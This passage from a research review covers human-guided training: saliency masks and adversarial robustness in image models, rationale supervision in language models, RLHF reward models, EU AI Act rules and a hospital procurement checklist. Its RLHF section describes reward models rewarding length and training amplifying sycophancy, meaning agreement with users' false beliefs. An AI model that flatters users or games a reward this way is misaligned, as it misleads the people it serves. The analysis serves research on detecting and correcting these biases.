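The researchers trained networks to recognise 200 species of bird, using outlines of the birds as human masks. They also tried maps that a program computed from another network's gradients. They compared these with two methods that use no human maps, friendly adversarial training (FAT) and PART. FAT trains on images changed just enough to cause an error. PART allows only smaller changes to pixels outside the regions that most influence the model's predictions. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over five runs, when AutoAttack could change any pixel.

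| Training | Unaltered | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.72% | 0.15% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary adversarial | 34.63% | 27.79% | 22.19% | 13.37% | 4.59% |
| SIP-AT, human outlines | 52.28% | 42.65% | 33.74% | 19.55% | 5.04% |
| SIP-AT, program's maps | 57.21% | 43.97% | 31.68% | 13.67% | 1.64% |
| FAT | 53.19% | 43.95% | 35.26% | 20.89% | 5.60% |
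| PART | 46.68% | 38.00% | 30.07% | 17.54% | 4.19% |

Training with human outlines clearly improved on ordinary adversarial training, mostly because the guided model was better at recognising birds in unaltered images. Under attack at ε = 1, it kept 82% of the accuracy it had on unaltered images, while the ordinary adversarially trained model kept 80%. The guided model was still 21 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the standard model, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who expects no attacks.

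The gain may not have come from the outlines' content, because SIP-AT also weakens the training attack by protecting some pixels. FAT, which weakens the attack in another way and uses no human maps, scored slightly higher at every level, both here and with DenseNet. PART restricts changes in roughly the opposite places to SIP-AT, yet it also beat ordinary adversarial training at every level except ε = 8. Training with fixed random masks that cover as much area as the birds would show whether the location of the protected pixels matters.

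The program's maps sometimes included helpful surroundings, such as a hummingbird feeder. This may explain why they led to higher accuracy than the outlines on unaltered images but lower accuracy under stronger attacks. The two kinds of map also differ in area and shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of human judgement.

Redgrave and Czajka also asked 330 people whether bird images had been altered. Participants nearly always missed changes at ε = 1, but identified most altered images at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8. Resistance to small changes is therefore especially valuable when a person checks the images. The participants had seen examples of altered images beforehand, so a busy reviewer would probably notice fewer alterations. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) suggests comparing a model's saliency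 map with a prediction of where people would look, since a mismatch might reveal tampering. However, the paper notes that networks that predict human attention are also vulnerable to attack.

### Explanation guidance combined with adversarial training

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with an explanation penalty in a method called EGAT:

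L = L_cls + λ₁L_adv + λ₂L_egl + λ₃L_reg

L_cls is the ordinary classification loss. L_adv keeps the predictions and the Grad-CAM map stable when an attack alters the image, and L_egl makes the map match a guide map. L_reg adds blended training images and favours concise saliency maps. In the main experiments the guide map is only a greyscale copy of the image, so they don't test whether expert knowledge helps.

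The ablation removes one component at a time to show which ones contribute to robustness. The table gives accuracy under PGD attacks on wildlife photographs from four camera locations. "Guidance" here means matching the greyscale map.

| Camera location | Unguided | Guidance alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 9.82% | 36.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| 43 | 16.37% | 18.89% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
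| 46 | 3.61% | 4.35% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
| 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |

Guidance alone barely helped at location 46. It seemed to help more at locations 38 and 100, but the guided model there also kept L_reg, which the unguided model lacked, so the extra training images may account for some of the gain. Once the model had adversarial training, guidance added almost nothing or did harm. Across the paper's eight datasets, adding guidance raised accuracy under attack on two, by less than one point each, and lowered it on five, by up to 7.1 points.

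Chen and colleagues' main attack used 10 steps and ε = 0.02, or about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale. An undefended ResNet-50 still got 38.5% right on one of their datasets, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's undefended ResNet-50 got none right under AutoAttack at ε = 2 on the same scale. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a stronger attack would lower Chen and colleagues' scores. They tried three other attacks, including one based on an image generator, but not AutoAttack.

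Their theory also covers less than the paper suggests. It splits an image into an object and a background, assumes that only the object determines the label, and limits how much a change Δ to the background can alter the output:

‖f(x_new) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δ‖ + (κ/2) · ‖Δ‖²

Here g is the gradient for the background, and κ limits how quickly the gradient can change. The paper applies this result to adversarial examples, but attackers can also alter the object, which the formula doesn't cover.

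Chen and colleagues discuss failures on new types of image that have not been attacked. In one case, they trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, and tested on another collection, VOC2007. EGAT's accuracy was 46.59%, below the unguided model's 48.01%. The researchers suggest that saliency maps can be unreliable in cluttered scenes and may then strengthen a spurious pattern. Another possible cause is that the features that identify an object differ between collections, so a rule that keeps the explanation stable holds the model to the wrong features. Replacing the greyscale guide with human-labelled maps raised accuracy to 56.80%, which suggests that human knowledge can help with distribution shift. The researchers did not test the human-labelled maps under attack.

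Concentrated saliency maps are weak evidence that human guidance made a model robust. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that adversarial training alone made gradient maps concentrate on fewer pixels. On CIFAR-10, it also raised accuracy under PGD attack from 4.8% to 54.3%. The maps became more stable under added image noise but less stable relative to changes in the model's output.

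### Models that resemble people

Another approach is to make a model's internal workings more like the brain's. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to classify photographs and also predict the EEG signals (electrical activity at the scalp) of people who viewed them. It tested 24 designs with recordings from 10 people and three seeds each. The gains in accuracy under attack were modest, but they tended to be larger in networks that predicted the signals better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.61.

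Shuffled and random signals also improved robustness, as in the placebo tests on visual question answering. Real EEG improved it most, but the researchers showed this comparison for the design that had been most robust with real EEG, which favours real EEG over the placebos. The attacks were also gradient-based, so the study gives only limited evidence that information from the brain makes networks robust.

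A broader comparison found little connection between resemblance to people and robustness. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) scored 118 models on 106 benchmarks and tested them with AutoAttack. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in robustness. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% at the smallest ε and no significant amount at larger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better, especially those that test whether a model recognises objects by shape or texture. These are correlations between existing models, so they don't show that training a model for a higher score on such a benchmark would make it more robust.

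Hoak and colleagues left out seven networks designed to imitate an early stage of visual processing because AutoAttack could not run on them. The researchers attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier work may have overestimated these networks' robustness.

Adversarial training doesn't necessarily make models categorise images as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues paired up four robust models, generated 1,008 images on which the two models in a pair disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the models' answers. Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, but the average had to be about 50% because whenever one model in a pair agreed with a person, the other disagreed. A more informative test used 17 other robust models that weren't involved in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people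 agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Noise and changes in lighting

Resistance to adversarial attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary image corruption, or the reverse, so each needs its own test. Safarani and colleagues, whose work Guo and colleagues review, trained a network both to classify images and to predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. This made it more robust to 14 kinds of image distortion. The added training signal was brain activity rather than marks showing where to look.

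*Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) is a more direct test of guidance about where to look. Pani and Yang trained a robotics model that follows written instructions to move objects, using a penalty to make the model's attention match human gaze as predicted by an existing network. In a separate check, the 64 regions the network ranked highest overlapped by 82.3% with those people looked at most. The table shows success rates without and with guidance on three sets of simulated tasks.

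| Tasks | Normal conditions | Changed lighting | Camera noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% / 95.5% | 77.2% / 89.1% | 82.1% / 91.3% |
| Object | 91.7% / 97.3% | 84.5% / 92.8% | 85.8% / 93.5% |
| Goal | 84.3% / 92.6% | 80.4% / 89.7% | 79.6% / 88.9% |

Most of the guided model's advantage was already there under normal conditions. Changed lighting lowered success by an average of 6.6 points without guidance and 4.6 points with it, while camera noise lowered success by 4.8 points without guidance and 3.9 points with it. On the spatial tasks, noise lowered the guided model's success slightly more than the unguided model's. Guidance may therefore have made the model more resistant to corruption, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that it improved the model in general. The published results for corrupted images don't include the variation between runs.

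The strength of the penalty mattered far more. With a weight of 0.001, success under normal conditions averaged 90.8% across four sets of tasks, compared with 82.0% without guidance. A weight of 0.01 removed almost the whole gain, and a weight of 10 cut success to 41.6%. Pani and Yang did not test shuffled gaze maps, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from human gaze and how much from gently constraining attention. Adding similar noise and lighting changes to the training images would be another useful comparison, since it requires no gaze data.

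## Language models trained on human rationales and preferences

Text models learn shortcuts too. If most offensive posts in the training data mention a username, a classifier may learn to treat any post with a username as offensive. People can try to prevent this with rationales, in which they mark the words in a text that justify its label or write sentences explaining the label. Developers can train a model's attention to follow the marked words, make the model select a few sentences before it answers, or train it to write an explanation with its answer.

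### Training attention on marked words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose attention weights control how much each layer draws on each token (a word or part of a word). Attention supervision adds a penalty to the loss when these weights differ from the human marks, much as CYBORG does with image regions.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether this makes a model rely on the marked words. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative extracts of film reviews, then tested them on similar extracts and on four other collections of reviews. The table gives averages over 15 seeds. The last two columns show the AUC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, first using the top layer's attention and then using DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network.

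| Training | F1, familiar reviews | F1, four other collections | AUC, top-layer attention | AUC, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 94.4% | 90.1% | 0.356 | 0.575 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 94.3% | 91.0% | 0.786 | 0.578 |
| Strict penalty across all layers | 91.1% | 88.1% | 0.632 | 0.813 |

The ordinary penalty made the top layer's attention look much more human, but DecompX measurements showed almost no change in which words the model used. Greater reliance on the marked words therefore can't explain the small gain on new collections. Much of the gain came from fewer bad runs. On one collection the average rose by 2.1 points, about 1.6 standard errors, while the standard deviation between runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4.

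The strict version covered every layer and didn't let training accept a worse match with the marked words in order to improve predictions. It made the model rely on the marked words, but accuracy fell on both familiar and new reviews. The marks may leave out words the model needs.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested attention supervision on 14 versions of six tasks with four small models. The supervision raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version, about as often as we would expect if it had no effect. The clearest gain was in BERT, an older model, at recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data. Its F1 rose by 14% on those topics and by 1% on familiar ones, but the other three models showed no reliable gain on this task. The researchers mostly used default settings, so more tuning might have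 helped.

They also found that, when combining several people's marks on hateful posts, including every word anyone had marked generally worked better than including only the words everyone had marked. Similarly, Kittisut and colleagues found that pooling several readers' gaze on X-rays helped more than using one reader's gaze.

Guidance may move a decision in the right direction but not far enough to correct it. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a post that compares refugees to rabid animals. Guidance shifted the model's attention to the words people had marked and raised the probability of "hate speech" from 7% to 39%, but the model still chose the milder label "offensive", with a probability of 60%.

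### Selecting text before answering

Another design splits the model into a selector, which chooses a few sentences from the text, and a predictor, which answers using only those sentences. A misleading sentence can do little harm if the selector skips it. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a distracting sentence to each test passage. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried", which doesn't affect the right answer. The table gives accuracy before and after the addition on FEVER, which involves checking claims against a passage, and MultiRC, which involves judging proposed answers to questions.

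| Model | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, no human rationales | 90.7% / 77.9% | 70.7% / 63.0% |
| Reads everything, human rationales | 91.9% / 77.1% | 71.5% / 64.0% |
| Selects first, no human rationales | 87.8% / 82.6% | 65.4% / 63.6% |
| Selects first, human rationales | 90.2% / 81.4% | 68.7% / 63.7% |

Selecting a rationale first made the models more resistant to distraction, but training the selector on human rationales increased the drop in accuracy caused by adding a distracting sentence. The drop rose from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC, mostly because accuracy on the original passages was higher. Human rationales made little difference to accuracy on either dataset when the distracting sentence was present.

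When the distracting sentence came first in a FEVER passage, the selector trained on human rationales chose it 88% of the time, compared with 56% for the other selector. Human-marked evidence often shares words with the claim, so the selector may have learned to choose any sentence that does.

The researchers got better results by adding two random Wikipedia sentences to each training passage and penalising the selector for choosing them, which needed no extra human marks. On FEVER, this raised accuracy with the distracting sentence to 87.0% without human rationales and 86.1% with them.

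Selecting words first can also make a model more vulnerable to distracting text. On hotel reviews rated for cleanliness, distracting sentences cut accuracy from 94.0% to 59.3% for a model that selected words first, and from 99.5% to 79.3% for one that used the full review. When the researchers added a sentence calling a car "dirty" or "clean", the selector chose that adjective 98.5% of the time.

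### Writing an explanation with the answer

Written explanations can work well against a strong planted shortcut. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023), Ludan, Meng and colleagues made training sets of 1,000 examples in which a shortcut, such as the length of the text, matched the label perfectly. They trained GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, either to give only the answer or to write an explanation first, using human-written explanations. The test examples didn't have the planted pattern. The table gives accuracy averaged over the planted shortcuts.

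| Task | Answer only, no planted shortcut | Answer only, shortcut | Explanation first, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 84.2% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 91.6% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Choosing the more sensible sentence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Detecting offensive posts | 79.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy on the first two tasks, none on the third and about a quarter on the fourth. On the second task, they improved on answer-only training only when the shortcut's correlation with the label was above 0.8, and many real shortcuts are weaker than that. When no shortcut was planted, writing explanations lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points for the largest GPT-3 model and by 13.2 points for the smallest.

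As a control on the first two tasks, the researchers also gave each training example an explanation from another example with the same label. These irrelevant explanations still raised accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 10.25 for the real ones. So the content of the explanations mattered, unlike that of the human cues in the best-known tests on visual question answering. The exact gain is uncertain because the paper gives both 76.0% and 85.8% for what appears to be the same unguided result.

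Explanations that GPT-3 generated when given the correct labels and ten human examples also raised accuracy, by 8.3 and 10.1 points on the two tasks. Human explanations raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points.

Results were less encouraging with shortcuts that occur naturally in the data. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested six smaller models on questions where common shortcuts give the wrong answer. With 1,000 training examples, training on explanations raised BART-large's accuracy on these questions from 73.8% to 75.9%, while training on shuffled explanations lowered it to 71.3%. With larger training sets, explanations made most of the models rely more on shortcuts when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

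These models wrote the explanation after the answer, so the words of the explanation couldn't influence the answer. That may partly account for the difference from the GPT-3 results, but the models, the shortcuts and the amount of data also differed.

More recent studies mostly use explanations written by other models, so they test the training format more than human expertise. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate the naturalness of conversations. Across seven test sets, the mean squared error averaged 0.0179 with labels alone and 0.0124 with explanations. Replacing each explanation with random words taken from all the explanations gave 0.0154, which kept about 45% of the gain. Random dictionary words kept about 20%. The models that wrote the explanations also produced the ratings for six of the test sets, so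 part of the improvement may come from imitating those models more closely.

The effect of training on rationales also depends on the kind of task. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), training on model-written reasoning lowered accuracy on 11 of 18 tasks but raised it by more than 40 percentage points on all four mathematics datasets. In mathematics, writing out the steps probably helps the model calculate the answer, which is a different benefit from learning which evidence to use.

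### How a reward model learns a shortcut

Preference training uses human judgement in another way. In its standard form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it has three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its starting behavior.

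Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(people prefer answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match people's choices, but the formula does not limit which features can determine a score. Longer answers are often more complete, so people tend to choose them, and a reward model can predict many of those choices from length alone.

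*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies several such features that a program can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols for bold text. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user's stated opinions and assumptions instead of answering objectively.

An invented example shows how the third step can turn a mild human bias into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and people prefer an answer that agrees with it 60% of the time. The formula then gives agreement a score advantage of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer y after training is proportional to

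π_start(y) · e^(β·r(y))

where π_start(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly training pursues a high score. Each increase of 1 in β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| β | Agreement, starting from 50% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

At β = 10, the language model almost always agrees if it initially favored neither agreeing nor disagreeing, although people preferred agreement only 60% of the time. A model that can already identify the belief as false is somewhat resistant, but strong training can weaken this resistance.

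### Measured effects on length and agreement

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two findings about length that fit this account. Longer answers are over-represented among the answers people choose, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for length.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated and scored 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

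They then generated several answers to each prompt with a language model that hadn't been through RLHF and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the model agreed with the mistake more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. So whether aiming for a higher reward is harmful depends on which answers the reward favours. A version of the model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version without it.

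A reward model may favour responses that agree with the user even when it can recognise the right answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for this by keeping only the questions that a reward model gets right when the user suggests no answer, then adding a suggested answer to each. Any new errors must come from the suggestion.

### What current corrections achieve

Correcting for length can remove useful information along with the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that Bu and colleagues tested two corrections. One balanced answer lengths in the training data, and the other separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both weakened the link between length and reward but made the reward model worse at predicting people's choices overall. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

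Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that when a reward model relies on several related shortcuts, blocking one shifts the language model towards the others. The same thing happened in the earlier linear example, where an unmarked shortcut gained weight as the penalty on the marked one increased.

Sycophancy is harder to isolate. Simple corrections remove one direction from the reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. *One Bias After Another* finds that these corrections don't work well for sycophancy because the bias lies along the same direction as the signal for quality.

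Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the right λ stops training from increasing agreement and otherwise changes the result as little as possible. In the invented example, a λ of about 0.41 cancels the advantage. They haven't trained a model with this version of the penalty, although Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by using a similar one to choose among several answers. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false and detect agreement reliably, or the language model may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

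A cheaper idea is to have someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers. A person who writes a prompt containing a mistake may prefer an answer that repeats it, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent judges would produce less sycophantic models.

### How a preference differs from an expert mask

An expert mask shows which parts of an example should matter, while a preference shows only which answer is better. If people prefer a long, polite and accurate answer to a short, blunt and inaccurate one, their choice fits a rule based on length or politeness as well as it fits one based on accuracy. The reward model is trained with the preference as its label, so learning from preferences alone is a form of standard training, and we should expect shortcuts.

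*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because comparing two answers discards the reasons for the choice. More data with the same bias won't help, since even in the ideal case the training formula reproduces that bias exactly. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because the same formula will reward correction if judges check the facts and consistently choose accurate corrections over agreeable mistakes. Shapira and colleagues' reward models already favored correction on most prompts.

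Developers can add some of the missing reasons. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) scores answers on a rubric that lists separate behaviors, and learns from preferences how much weight to give each one. Those preferences came from a language model that followed written principles discouraging sycophancy, but the learned weight still rewarded it. The researchers then barred negative weights for desirable behaviors and positive weights for undesirable ones. Penalizing sycophancy made the trained model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

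This rule resembles an expert mask because it limits which features can raise the score. It also covers only the behaviors on the list, just as a mask covers only the regions an expert marks. Assigning the signs at random would be a placebo test.

Rubrics can introduce their own shortcuts. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites one case in which 90.2% of the rubric's weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for including something. Longer answers tended to meet more of those criteria, and training made the answers longer.

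Several lessons from image classifiers apply to reward models. Developers need a matched baseline and test pairs in which the shortcut favors the worse answer, such as a long, inaccurate answer paired with a short, accurate one. They also need pairs in which the longer answer is better, to detect overcorrection.

Region masks are less useful because length and tone are properties of the whole answer. Marking a false sentence could show the reward model where an error is, but it wouldn't stop the model from favouring length elsewhere.

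Errors can also matter more in a reward model than in an image classifier. A language model in training learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, whereas X-rays don't change in response to a classifier's errors. Accuracy on a fixed set of human comparisons can therefore overstate how safe a reward model is to train against. Developers also need to compare the language model's answers before and after preference training, checking their length, accuracy and agreement with false beliefs.

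## Deciding how far to rely on a guided model

A hospital buying a guided model, or a regulator approving one, has to decide how much the guidance should count in the model's favour.

### The case for giving guidance weight

Coglianese and Crum argue that guidance should be a major consideration when a model's mistakes could endanger people's safety or rights. They start from management-based regulation, which sets few fixed technical rules and requires a firm to identify its product's risks, set up its own controls and check that they work. They expect AI law to take this form because AI systems and their uses vary so much. Training deserves close attention from regulators who want evidence of careful management, because it is arguably the only stage at which people can influence what the model learns. Testing happens after the model has learned, and disclosing basic details of the training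 is unlikely to be enough evidence if the developer mostly left the model to find its own patterns.

The argument is most persuasive for systems that act without a person checking each decision, because nobody can catch a mistake before it takes effect. Coglianese and Crum also point out that relying on people alone has its own risks. If guidance made a model safe enough for a use that would otherwise be unacceptable, a ban could leave patients worse off.

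They also suggest that well-documented guidance might speed up approval, and that regulators might grant waivers or relax some scrutiny. They compare this to the fast track that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers for urgently needed drugs, though they concede the comparison isn't exact.

Coglianese and Crum are more cautious about guidance in their later article, *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They mainly defend management-based regulation, citing reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness after similar rules were introduced. They would have firms consider guided training and explain their decision, but would not require them to use it. They describe guided models as "still fragile" and note that expert marks are costly and don't always work. They also warn that firms may treat the process as a formality unless someone audits them.

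### Evidence of a process and evidence of behaviour

Records of guidance show how a developer made a model, but a regulator also needs to know how the model behaves. Two developers could keep equally good records of their radiologists' marks, yet only one of their models might work at a new hospital. In Crum and Czajka's comparison of seven guided methods, four did worse than the unguided network on fake irises.

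Good records might be only weak evidence that a guided model is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all guided models would fail at a new hospital, and that 90% of the sound models and 80% of the failing ones have good records. Seeing good records then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to only 53%. If 90% of sound models and 10% of failing ones pass a test at a new hospital, passing raises that probability from 50% to 90%.

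The comparison with drugs also favours testing. Coglianese and Crum describe a fast-track drug as showing early advantages over existing treatments, which is evidence about results. The equivalent for an X-ray model, however it was trained, would be a good early result at a hospital the developer hadn't used.

The general case for management-based regulation is also weaker for a model with one narrow task. That case assumes that performance tests are hard to write for technology with so many uses, but Coglianese and Crum accept that such tests are reasonable for well-defined tasks such as automatic braking. Detecting pneumonia is a similar task. In one of their examples, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona street at night in 2018. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier but couldn't identify her, and the person supervising it was allegedly watching television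 on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have called for more night-time testing, in which case better management would have helped by leading to a better test.

A reviewer still needs good records of who marked the images, how the developer settled disagreements and which data determined the strength of the guidance. Without them, tracing an expert's error or repeating a placebo run is much harder. A regulator could reasonably ask fewer questions about training when the records are good, but they can't replace a test on new data.

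### What EU law requires

In their 2024 paper, published before the European Union adopted its AI Act, Coglianese and Crum quoted a draft of Article 14 that called for oversight measures "built, when technically feasible, into the high-risk AI system". They read this as an invitation to involve people in training. The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, keeps the phrase but concerns oversight while the system is in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Guided training could help them interpret the output if it produced faithful saliency maps, but a provider could build in oversight measures, such as a stop button, without changing how it trains the model.

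Providers can't use human oversight to make up for a system's poor performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is for risks that persist after a provider has met the EU AI Act's other requirements, including those on data, accuracy and robustness. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, but sets no minimum score. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against adversarial examples.

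Neither article requires or mentions guided training. The high-risk requirements also do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them, partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An AI component of such a product counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs a third-party assessment.

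According to its recitals, the amendment lets the European Union limit an AI Act requirement where the law covering a product already gives equivalent protection. A developer therefore couldn't qualify for a relaxed requirement just by using a particular training method.

The rules for medical devices could still change. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes a December 2025 proposal to exempt medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements while keeping them within its scope. MedTech Europe, an industry association, had wanted device law alone to govern these products, but its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported in May that they would remain subject to the requirements. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that assess devices, confirms that the requirements will apply directly. But in late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación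 de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December on a revision of device law. Device regulators such as the FDA also issue their own guidance on AI, so developers have to check the rules in each market.

### Whether convincing maps make people accept wrong answers

Guidance could help a model's users as well as the model. Coglianese and Crum argue that people lose trust in a model that looks at things they would ignore, and that the person and model then perform worse together. Guided models often have more plausible maps, so users may trust them more. But a plausible map can accompany a wrong answer, and greater trust is useful only if users still reject wrong answers.

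The evidence on this risk is limited and indirect. Coglianese and Crum report that overall performance fell in a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which clinicians chose antidepressants with machine-learning recommendations. They also cite disappointing results from another 2021 study, by Bansal and colleagues, in which people worked with AI explanations. They add that confidence in an AI's ability can lead people to rely on it too much. These findings are a reason for concern, but they don't show how often a guided model's map would lead a doctor to accept a wrong answer.

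The effect would also depend on how accurate the model is. If there are only two possible answers, a reader who sees the model's answer can make a mistake by rejecting a right one or accepting a wrong one:

share of mistakes = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

Here a is the share of the model's answers that are right, r is the share of right answers that the reader accepts, and w is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts. As an invented example, suppose adding maps raises r from 90% to 96% and w from 40% to 60%.

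| Model's accuracy | Reader's mistakes per 1,000 X-rays, without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 130 | 96 |
| 70% | 190 | 208 |

The maps make readers accept more wrong answers in both cases. When the model is right 90% of the time, they still reduce the total number of mistakes because readers also reject fewer right answers. When its accuracy is below about 77%, the maps increase the total. A study at a hospital where the model works well could therefore find that the maps help, even though they would do harm at a hospital where it works badly.

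A buyer can test directly whether the maps make radiologists more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Radiologists would read X-rays with known diagnoses, some with maps and some without, including many that the model gets wrong. The buyer would then compare how many wrong answers they accept with and without maps. A third condition could use a placebo map that highlights the lungs regardless of what the model used. If the placebo raises acceptance as much as the real map, the radiologists are probably responding to the map's appearance.

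Warning users about automation bias may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a radiologist who sees the model's answer and a convincing map before studying the X-ray may find it hard to judge it independently. The hospital could ask her to record her own reading first, then check whether she accepts fewer wrong answers.

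### What to request, and in what order

Before seeing any results, the buyer should write down the intended use, the patients it covers and the minimum acceptable performance. Otherwise the buyer can easily settle for whatever the model achieves. The table lists what to request, starting with the tests most likely to rule the model out.

| Step | What to request | Result that should stop deployment |
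|---|---|---|
| 1. New site | Detection and false-alarm rates at a hospital used neither for training nor for choosing settings; results with any known shortcut removed and reversed | Performance below the minimum at the site, or a change in the shortcut that pushes it below |
| 2. Subgroups | The same rates by scanner, sex, age, severity of disease and presence of medical devices | Performance below the minimum in any group that the intended use includes |
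| 3. Comparison models | Unguided models trained on the same data, with equal tuning and several seeds; a simpler remedy, such as rebalanced data | A clearly better result from a comparison model, which the buyer should then consider instead |
| 4. Corruption and attacks | Results with realistic noise, blur and contrast changes; strong attacks on the whole image if anyone has a motive to deceive the model | Performance below the minimum under conditions likely to occur in use |
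| 5. People using the model | Radiologists' accuracy with and without the model and its maps | More harmful mistakes with the model than without it |
| 6. Placebo runs | Models trained with fixed random masks and with masks from other images | None |

Placebo runs come last because a model can be safe and useful even if the experts' marks contributed nothing. If random masks work as well as the experts' marks, the buyer can still use the model but has no reason to pay extra for the expertise or expect it to help in the developer's other products. A regulator considering giving guidance special weight would need the placebo results much earlier.

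The order also starts with the steps a buyer can do alone. A hospital can run the first two with its own X-rays and a finished model, but the comparison and placebo models have to come from the developer. For a fake-iris detector, attacks should be tested earlier, because people who present fakes are trying to deceive it.

A model that should fail a test can appear to pass if the test set is small. Zech and colleagues' Indiana test set had 39 pneumonia cases. If a model detects 90% of that many cases, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 200 cases it is about 4 points. A subgroup with a handful of patients is best treated as untested, and the buyer can leave it out of the permitted use until there are more data.

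### An invented hospital case

Suppose a developer trains a guided pneumonia detector on X-rays from hospitals A and B. Hospital C wants to use it to move likely pneumonia cases to the front of the queue. Radiologists will still read every X-ray, but a patient the model misses will wait longer. The hospitals therefore decide in advance that the model must flag at least 90% of patients with pneumonia.

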